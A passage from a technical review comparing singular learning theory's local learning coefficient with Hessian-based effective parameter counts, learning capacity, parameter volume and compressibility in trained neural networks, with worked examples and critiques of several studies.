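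| 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Half the sum | 1.27 | 1.05 |

Squaring matters most for directions near or below the cutoff. The derivative of h/(h + z) with respect to log n is h/(h + z) minus its square. C therefore equals ½N_eff minus the derivative of ½N_eff with respect to log n, so C and ½N_eff are equal once more data no longer raise N_eff.

LaMont and Wiggins derived a special case for a Gaussian model with K unknown means. Its learning capacity is

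K / [2(1 + n₀/n)²],

where n₀ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Here n₀/n is the same as z/h. When n is far below n₀ the capacity is close to zero, which they compare to the way some motions of a physical system stop contributing to its heat capacity at extreme temperatures.

Learning capacity can also fall with more data. If the means must be whole numbers, a large enough sample identifies them exactly and the capacity drops to zero. In another example, LaMont and Wiggins used a three-parameter model of a mixture of two populations that decay at different rates. With 100 observations and both populations present, the capacity was 1.5, the regular value for three parameters. When only one population was present, the model was singular and the capacity was 0.61.

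The variance of the loss can also be used to estimate λ. Cai describes an estimator, proposed by Imai in 2019, that multiplies the variance of the sampled loss by (nβ)². It doesn't require subtracting the loss at w₀, and Imai proved that it converges to λ under suitable conditions. On a quadratic loss with a Gaussian pull, it equals exactly half the sum of the squares of MacKay's terms, with z = g/(nβ). The variance and LLC estimators can therefore give different values (1.05 and 1.27 here) even with perfect sampling.

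Noise from measuring the loss on small batches inflates the variance. Cai corrects for this by evaluating each sampled network on several batches. In small MNIST networks after 40 epochs of training, the noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value. The corrected estimate still depends on the pull and the slope. A linear loss adds (nβs)²/g to the variance estimate and subtracts the same amount from the LLC estimate.

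### Measuring the capacity of trained networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured the learning capacity C of deep networks. They trained 100 networks at each data-set size, from 200 to 50,000 examples for images, and recorded the loss on held-out data. They then fitted a curve to these losses and calculated C from how quickly the loss fell as n grew. Because the method needs only held-out losses, it also works for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no Hessian.

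The method does not estimate λ in general, although Chen and colleagues suggest that it does. In the theory, the capacity equals λ for Bayesian predictions, but Chen and colleagues measured the losses of individually trained networks. For example, the network w³x with a true slope of zero has a λ of 1/6. Its best fit has an excess test loss of 1/(2n), so the method would give a capacity of 1/2.

These are the capacities at the largest sample sizes:

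| Network | Data | Weights | Capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, odd or even | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet | MNIST, odd or even | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| ALLCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| RNN | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

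Even after doubling, every capacity is less than 4% of the number of weights. This supports the claim that trained networks have far fewer effective parameters than weights, though the MNIST error bars are nearly as large as the estimates.

The evidence that lower capacity goes with better predictions is much weaker. On CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2, the network with the higher capacity had the lower test loss. Chen and colleagues also compared architectures at each sample size using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The average τ was 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and −0.03 for WikiText-2. They describe the first two as good correlations, but 0.22 is low.

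A test on artificial data was more convincing. Chen and colleagues kept the network the same and made the inputs vary along fewer and fewer directions. The capacity fell from 1,117 ± 221 to 70 ± 19, a change far larger than the error bars. Kendall's τ between capacity and test loss was still between about 0 and 0.15 on these data sets.

They also compared the capacity with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that depends on the prior and on n. This is a version of MacKay's count with a sharp cutoff. The rank correlation was 0.99 for the fully connected network but only 0.2, and not statistically significant, for LeNet. Because the threshold falls as n grows, this count would tend to rise with n, as the capacity usually does, so even the correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence of a link between them than it appears.

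The results for double descent were also mixed. Chen and colleagues plotted test loss against capacity for fully connected networks of different widths. The loss rose with capacity at five of the six sample sizes. At the other, 50,000 examples, the slope was not significant, and this was the sample size at which they had shown double descent as the number of weights increased. Some relationship between test loss and capacity was to be expected, because they calculated capacity from test losses.

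A sampling method that needs less computation gave much larger capacities but similar trends. The absolute values are uncertain, so networks should be compared using the same estimation method.

### A volume exponent at a chosen loss

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set the scale directly. They want to count the parameters that matter to what a trained network computes. They keep the volume definition of λ but do not let the loss tolerance ε shrink to zero:

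λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε.

Here V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameters with excess loss below ε. The effective parameter count at noise scale ε is 2λ(ε).

They also replace the training loss with a "behavioural loss", which compares the network with itself. For parameters w it is

L_B(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x_i, w) − f(x_i, w₀)‖²,

where w₀ is the trained parameter. This loss is zero at w₀ even if training stopped early, so there is always a minimum to study. And if other parameters have zero behavioural loss, they give the same outputs as w₀ on every training input. Equal training loss does not guarantee this, because two networks can make different mistakes with the same average cost.

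At w₀, the Hessian of the behavioural loss has no residual term and, for a model with unit Gaussian noise, equals twice the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. For the network abx, which weight decay holds slightly away from its best fit, MacKay's count approached 1.5, while the behavioural loss gives exactly 1 in the limit of small ε.

Bushnaq and colleagues state that the behavioural loss gives a learning coefficient at least as high as the training loss does, but this is not always true. For example, if the network w²x is fitted to y = −x plus noise, the best parameter is w = 0. The excess training loss is w² + ½w⁴, which gives 2λ = 1, while the behavioural loss is w⁴, which gives 2λ = 1/2. Under squared error, the two coefficients are equal if the network fits every training example exactly.

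Their illustration of the scale is a loss with one parameter,

L = c²w² + w⁴,

where c is small. Writing x for the value of w² at which the loss equals ε, the exponent is

λ(ε) = ½ (c² + x)/(c² + 2x).

This is close to 1/4 when x is much larger than c² and close to 1/2 when x is much smaller. The change happens around x = c², where ε is 2c⁴, or 0.0002 for c = 0.1.

| Loss scale ε | Effective parameter count 2λ(ε) |
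|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 |

The paper puts the change in the exponent at a loss of c^(1/4), or 0.56 for c = 0.1, but the exponent is still close to 1/4 at a loss fifty times smaller. It also gives the volume at small scales as 2√ε/c², which should be 2√ε/c. Both appear to be slips, and neither changes the two limiting exponents.

For the same loss, MacKay's count is 0.02/(0.02 + z), since the curvature at the minimum is 2c² = 0.02. This count also approaches 1 at fine scales, but at coarse scales it goes to 0 instead of 1/2, because a large cutoff removes the quadratic term's contribution and no other term replaces it.

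On a purely quadratic loss the difference is reversed. For the five-curvature basin, 2λ(ε) is 5 at every ε small enough for the low-loss region to fit inside the chosen neighbourhood. If the parameters can move by at most 1, the direction with curvature 0.001 raises the loss by at most 0.0005, so it counts fully until ε reaches about 0.0005. The size of the neighbourhood therefore has an effect similar to a prior's.

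The LLC estimator is a smoothed version of λ(ε). If we measure volumes with the estimator's Gaussian weight around w₀, integration by parts gives

λ̂ = ∫ λ(ε) V(ε) exp(−nβε) dε / ∫ V(ε) exp(−nβε) dε.

The estimate is a weighted average of the exponents at different losses, with most of the weight near ε = λ̂/(nβ). For L = c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1 and a negligible pull, the estimate is 0.30 with 10,000 examples and 0.499 with 100 million. Its limit is 0.5, and it falls short only because the number of examples is finite.

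Flat directions that cross can also slow the approach to the limit. For a²b² with a and b both between −1 and 1, 2λ(ε) is 0.82 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.90 at ε = 10⁻⁸, though the limit is 1. The logarithm in the volume law causes the difference.

### Whether to take the limit

The best argument for taking ε to zero is that λ, unlike the volume at a fixed ε, does not depend on how one parameterises the network. The exponent λ(ε) depends less on the parameterisation than the volume does. Rescaling the weights by fixed factors multiplies every volume by the same number and leaves λ(ε) unchanged, provided one rescales the neighbourhood too. A nonlinear change of parameters can alter λ(ε) at any finite scale, but not λ.

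*Almost Bayesian* (2025) observes that taking the limit still leaves a scale to choose, the radius of the ball around the trained parameter. In theory any small enough ball gives the same answer, but nobody knows how small that is, and a larger ball may include a minimum with a lower λ.

A drawback of taking the limit ε → 0 is that λ can depend on features of the loss too small for any experiment to detect. For L = c²w² + w⁴, λ is 1/2 if c is one billionth and 1/4 if c is zero. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring losses of around 10⁻³⁶. At any fixed ε, λ(ε) changes smoothly with c.

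Bushnaq and colleagues add that a trained network usually contains some noise. They cite a small transformer trained on modular addition that performs better after researchers remove parts of it. An exact count would include those parts, which is a good reason to use a finite scale when the goal is to understand what a network has learned. λ is still the right coefficient for predicting how the free energy grows in the limit of many examples.

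A finite scale is also hard to avoid in practice. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, raising nβ makes an LLC estimate more local, but the estimate's bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(nβ), and its random error grows. If nβ is too small, the samples may cross into another basin.

Researchers have no agreed way to choose the scale. MacKay's method sets α by maximising the evidence, which gives a cutoff suited to the data and prior. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest matching it to the question being studied. For several networks trained on the same task from different random initialisations, they propose a loss about as large as the variation between those networks.

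The choice of scale matters less if the curvatures fall into two separate groups. Maddox and colleagues note that trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, and any cutoff in the gap between them gives almost the same count. Without a gap, one can report the count at several scales and check which conclusions hold across them. Cai did this for five MNIST training runs at four strengths of pull. The estimate dropped early in training and rose later in 19 of the 20 combinations, so this pattern did not depend much on the scale.

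## Both kinds of measure on trained networks

Nobody can yet calculate λ for a trained nonlinear network, so researchers cannot check LLC estimates against the true value. Instead, they compare the estimates with quantities that a complexity measure should track, such as test error or how far the network can be compressed. A few have also computed a Hessian quantity on the same networks. They used the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, because the rank and MacKay's count are much harder to obtain.

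### Eigenvalues near zero

In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) computed every Hessian eigenvalue of an MNIST classifier with 386 parameters. They trained it first with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and then with the full training set at each step to bring it closer to a minimum. Most eigenvalues were still close to zero or slightly negative. Only a few were clearly positive, and the largest was about 6. A small language model showed the same pattern, with a largest eigenvalue of about 217.

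The Hessian rank of such a network depends on the threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. Computed eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so counting every nonzero one would include nearly every parameter, while a threshold of 1 would leave only a few. The choice of threshold affects what the rank implies about λ. If the true rank were 10, 2λ could lie anywhere between 10 and 198, but if it were 386, 2λ would be exactly 386.

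Negative eigenvalues are also a problem for MacKay's count. With a cutoff of z = 0.01, a curvature of −0.005 contributes −1 to the count, −0.009 contributes −9, and −0.011 contributes +11. The LLC estimator has the same problem because on a quadratic loss it returns half of this sum whenever every curvature is above −z. If the curvature along a direction is below −z, the pull towards the trained parameter is too weak to hold the samples, and they move downhill until higher-order terms in the loss stop them. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem because its eigenvalues are never negative.

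Linear networks help explain why so many eigenvalues are near zero. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, studied networks that multiply their inputs by several matrices in turn. For example, a network with two matrices, 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights, but its output depends only on the product of the matrices, which is 10 × 784 and has 7,840 entries. If the network fits its data exactly, at least 90% of its Hessian eigenvalues are therefore zero.

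According to Singh and colleagues, at most 1,000 eigenvalues can be nonzero in a network of this shape. This limit is too low because their formula leaves out the eigenvalues that come from only one of the two matrices. If the second matrix has full rank, small changes to the first matrix alone can produce any small change in the product. With 784 independent inputs, all 7,840 directions then have positive curvature. Singh and colleagues are still right that most eigenvalues vanish.

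### What one can compute for a large network

A network with 6.6 million parameters has a Hessian with about 44 trillion entries, which would take about 174 terabytes to store at four bytes each. One can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing it, by differentiating the gradient a second time. In the experiments of Ignashin and colleagues, this took two or three times the peak memory of an ordinary forward pass.

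They used such products in the Lanczos algorithm to find the 20 directions of greatest curvature for a language model of this size. They ran 200 iterations, each averaged over five batches of four examples. The 20 eigenvalues lay between 46.5 and 55.8, so these values do not show where the positive curvatures end and the near-zero ones begin. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, even after further training on the full data set.

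The trace is far easier to estimate. Hutchinson's method draws a vector v whose entries are each randomly +1 or −1 and computes vᵀHv. The contributions from the off-diagonal entries of H cancel on average, so the mean of vᵀHv over many such vectors approximates the trace.

But the trace is not a count of parameters. One direction with a curvature of 100 contributes as much to it as 100 directions with a curvature of 1. It also changes when one rescales the weights. For a two-layer linear network that fits its data exactly, with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, the trace is

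tr H = d_out ‖W₁‖² + d_in ‖W₂‖²,

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying W₁ by 10 and dividing W₂ by 10 changes the trace but not the function. Singh and colleagues also found that the trace closely followed the total squared size of the weights when they trained two-layer and four-layer networks on CIFAR-10. A change in the trace during training may therefore reflect larger or smaller weights and not a more or less complex function.

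### The LLC and the trace on the same networks

Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) made an early, small comparison in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using either SGD or natural gradient descent (NGD). NGD multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so it takes larger steps along directions that hardly affect the predictions. The team estimated the LLC and the Hessian trace after every pass through the data.

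Both measures were higher for networks trained with NGD, and the LLC was higher across a range of network sizes. In practice, one must add a multiple of the identity to the Fisher matrix before inverting it, and a large multiple makes NGD behave like SGD. Reducing this multiple raised the LLC, as one would expect if NGD itself caused the difference.

In another experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until its loss and LLC had settled, then continued from that point with SGD and, separately, with NGD. The LLC often rose after the switch to NGD, and it rose faster with a higher learning rate. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold did not increase the LLC, although training and validation loss fell sharply. This is fairly good evidence that larger steps alone do not explain the rise under NGD.

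The experiments provide less evidence on whether either measure tracks complexity. Saghir and colleagues recorded validation loss but did not test whether the LLC or the trace predicted it. They also compared the networks at the same stage of training, when their training losses could differ. The paper gives the usual inverse temperature as log n, probably a misprint for the standard 1/log n. If the experiments did use log n with 60,000 examples, the cutoff would be about 121 times lower than the standard one.

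Over time, the LLC levelled off for both training methods, while the trace kept falling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a different pattern for its modular addition networks, which generalise late in training. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC and the trace both peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. Once accuracy had stopped improving, the LLC kept falling until it plateaued, but the trace began to rise.

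The paper concludes that curvature alone does not fully measure complexity. This is true of the trace, but MacKay's count could have behaved just like the LLC. The following table shows how, using invented curvatures given as multiples of the cutoff z.

| Curvatures | Trace | N_eff(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 directions at 100z | 1,000z | 9.9 |
| 10 directions at 10z | 100z | 9.1 |
| 10 directions at 10z and 90 at z | 190z | 54.1 |
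| 10 directions at 30z and 90 at 0.1z | 309z | 17.9 |

Between the first two rows, the trace falls by 90% but the count falls by only 8%, much as in the experiments with NGD. Between the last two rows, the trace rises by 63% while the count falls by two thirds, as in the late stage of modular addition. On a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate is half the count, so it would fall by the same percentages. Higher-order terms may have contributed to the real results, but they aren't needed to explain these comparisons.

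In the modular addition experiments, the LLC also followed validation loss closely, even though the estimates used only training data. The trace peaked and fell as the LLC did around the time the networks generalised. The two measures differed only later, after accuracy had stopped changing.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the networks reached a training loss near zero, so training loss could not have distinguished them.

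These experiments complement those of Maddox and colleagues, who varied the width of ResNet18 and found that N_eff followed the second fall in test loss. Varying the training settings instead keeps the parameter space the same, which makes the estimates easier to compare. MacKay's count with a fixed cutoff failed this kind of test when Wang and Roberts varied the learning rate.

The two studies used different networks, Wang and Roberts included learning rates high enough to make training unstable, and Lau and colleagues did not compute a Hessian count alongside the LLC. Their results therefore do not establish that the LLC succeeds where N_eff fails. The result from Lau and colleagues could also have a simpler explanation. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable along any direction with a curvature above 2/η, so a high learning rate tends to keep the steepest curvatures low. The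 sampling runs in the learning-rate experiments were also too short for directions of low curvature to count in full, so smaller curvatures could have lowered the estimates without any change in λ.

### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated a volume instead of an exponent. The volume is the probability that parameters drawn at random from the initialisation distribution land near a trained network. "Near" means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network's predictions stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01. Unlike λ, this probability depends on the sizes of the curvatures as well as their number. In that respect it is closer to MacKay's Occam penalty than to his count.

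Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by choosing random directions from the trained parameter and finding the distance r along each one at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. The volume is proportional to the average of r^d, where d is the number of parameters. With d in the millions, a few very flat directions account for almost all of this average, and a random sample nearly always misses them. They therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using the squared gradients that the training algorithm Adam stores. The estimate is correct on average and so is rarely far too high, which means a larger estimate is normally better.

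To compare volume with generalisation, they trained a "poisoned" image classifier of 3.4 million parameters, whose training loss included a term that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. By the end of training, it still fitted its ordinary training data, but it generalised worse than a normal network and had a smaller volume. Its volume had been the larger of the two until about 30,000 steps, around the time its validation loss moved away from the normal network's. The final networks also differed in volume when it was measured on ordinary training images, where the two behaved alike.

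This is encouraging evidence that volume can indicate poor generalisation, though it covers only one way of producing it. The absolute values are much less reliable. For Pythia-31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was one in 10 to the power of 360 million. As a description length, that is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits it takes to write out each weight as a standard floating-point number.

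Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff and found that the volume was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power d/2, as it would be for a regular model. Taken at face value, this scaling implies 2λ = d, which contradicts the evidence that networks are singular. They suggest that the scaling comes from using the divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian distribution over parameters.

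The method could also explain the slope of d/2, because this estimator would tend to give that slope whether or not the network was singular. Suppose the divergence is w₁² and does not depend on a second parameter, w₂. Under a Gaussian distribution, the true volume shrinks like the square root of the cutoff. But along any sampled direction that is not exactly flat, r is proportional to the square root of the cutoff, so r² is proportional to the cutoff. For a small enough cutoff, an average over a fixed set of such directions therefore shrinks in proportion to the cutoff, the regular rate for two parameters. The sample misses the narrow range of nearly flat directions that makes the true volume shrink more slowly.

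Volume can help explain which networks training finds only if training favours larger volumes. Scherlis and Belrose think this may hold between separate basins but not within one. Experiments by Ignashin and colleagues support the claim that it doesn't hold within a basin. When they restarted SGD many times from one trained point, the spread of the runs kept growing along nearly flat directions. Along steep directions, the spread settled at about the same width regardless of curvature, whereas a Bayesian posterior would be narrower along steeper directions.

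### Compressing language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the LLC against a practical measure of how much precision a network needs. They took Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at successive points in training, and quantised each one by rounding every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They measured compressibility as the smallest number of intervals that kept the rise in loss below 0.5.

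Models with higher LLC estimates needed finer rounding. Within each model, a straight line fitted the relationship over a large part of training, with an R² of about 0.98. This high R² is limited evidence, partly because the fits leave out some of the saved versions. The main problem is that the LLC and the number of intervals both generally rise during training, and any two steadily rising quantities will correlate. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the intervals against training time gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare models trained in different ways at the same point in training.

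Other forms of compression gave weaker results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but for Pythia-6.9B the relationship flattened late in training. Removing attention heads, the parts of the model that pass information between words, gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

The paper also proves a theorem about description length. If the true distribution is realisable, one can send a model and then the data with an excess of about λ log n over the best possible code. To connect this with rounding, Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that a grid cell should have no more volume than the region of low loss. For a loss tolerance ε, this gives

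bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

The formula predicts the right direction but not the right size. The LLC estimates for these models are in the hundreds. With λ = 690, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives one ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, but even rounding each weight to one of two values takes one bit. The argument leaves out the constant in the volume law and compares only volumes, and a cell with a small volume can still stick out of a long, narrow valley.

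On a quadratic loss, the trace is a better guide to the cost of rounding. If the grid has spacing Δ, the rounding errors have a variance of about Δ²/12. If they are also independent, the loss rises on average by

½ · (Δ²/12) · tr H = Δ² tr H / 24.

A larger trace therefore requires a finer grid. The sampler settings, g = 300 and nβ = 30, give a cutoff of 10. If most curvatures are well below 10, the LLC estimate is also roughly proportional to the trace. The number of intervals and the LLC estimate could then rise together because both increase with the trace, without any contribution from λ.

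Another experiment in the paper gives some evidence against this explanation. Urdshals and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal size to every weight, which directly tests the trace if the loss is quadratic. The noise a model could tolerate did not fall steadily as the LLC rose. The relationship was clearer when they made the noise proportional to each weight. But a rise of 0.5 in the loss is large, so the quadratic approximation may not hold in either experiment. Computing the trace for the same models would help settle whether the explanation is correct.

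### How far to trust the sampling

A single LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about three and a half hours on a processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. Urdshals and colleagues ran four sampling chains, each with only 100 steps for models with at least a billion parameters and 200 steps for smaller ones. They could not use the theoretically justified inverse temperature of 1/log n because it made the sampling unstable. The value they used instead affects the estimates, so they compare only different stages of the same model and assume the effect does not distort those comparisons. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so they also treat the compression results as a check on the estimates.

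The sampler is the adaptive kind that did best when Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five methods on linear networks. They also cite a proof that basic Langevin sampling diverges if the gradient of the loss grows faster than linearly with distance, as it does in those networks. The good results there must depend on the samples staying near the trained parameter, and it is unclear how far those results carry over to other networks.

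Different estimators can also disagree. Takio and Suzuki (2025) found in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* that estimates based on the variance of the loss fluctuated widely even in small statistical models.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies computed both MacKay's count and the LLC on the same trained network. Muta and Imaizumi came closest when they compared estimates of 2λ with the number of large eigenvalues in small networks. A direct comparison would not be difficult for a network as small as the 386-parameter classifier. One could compute every eigenvalue, evaluate N_eff at the cutoff z = g/(nβ), and run the LLC estimator with the same g and β.

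On a quadratic loss, N_eff and 2λ̂ would be equal, so any difference larger than the sampling error would come from higher-order terms. The behavioural loss, which compares a network's outputs with those of the trained network, would suit this test well. The trained parameter always minimises this loss, so the slope there is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Repeating the comparison at several cutoffs, on networks that generalise to different degrees, would show whether the higher-order terms help to predict test error.
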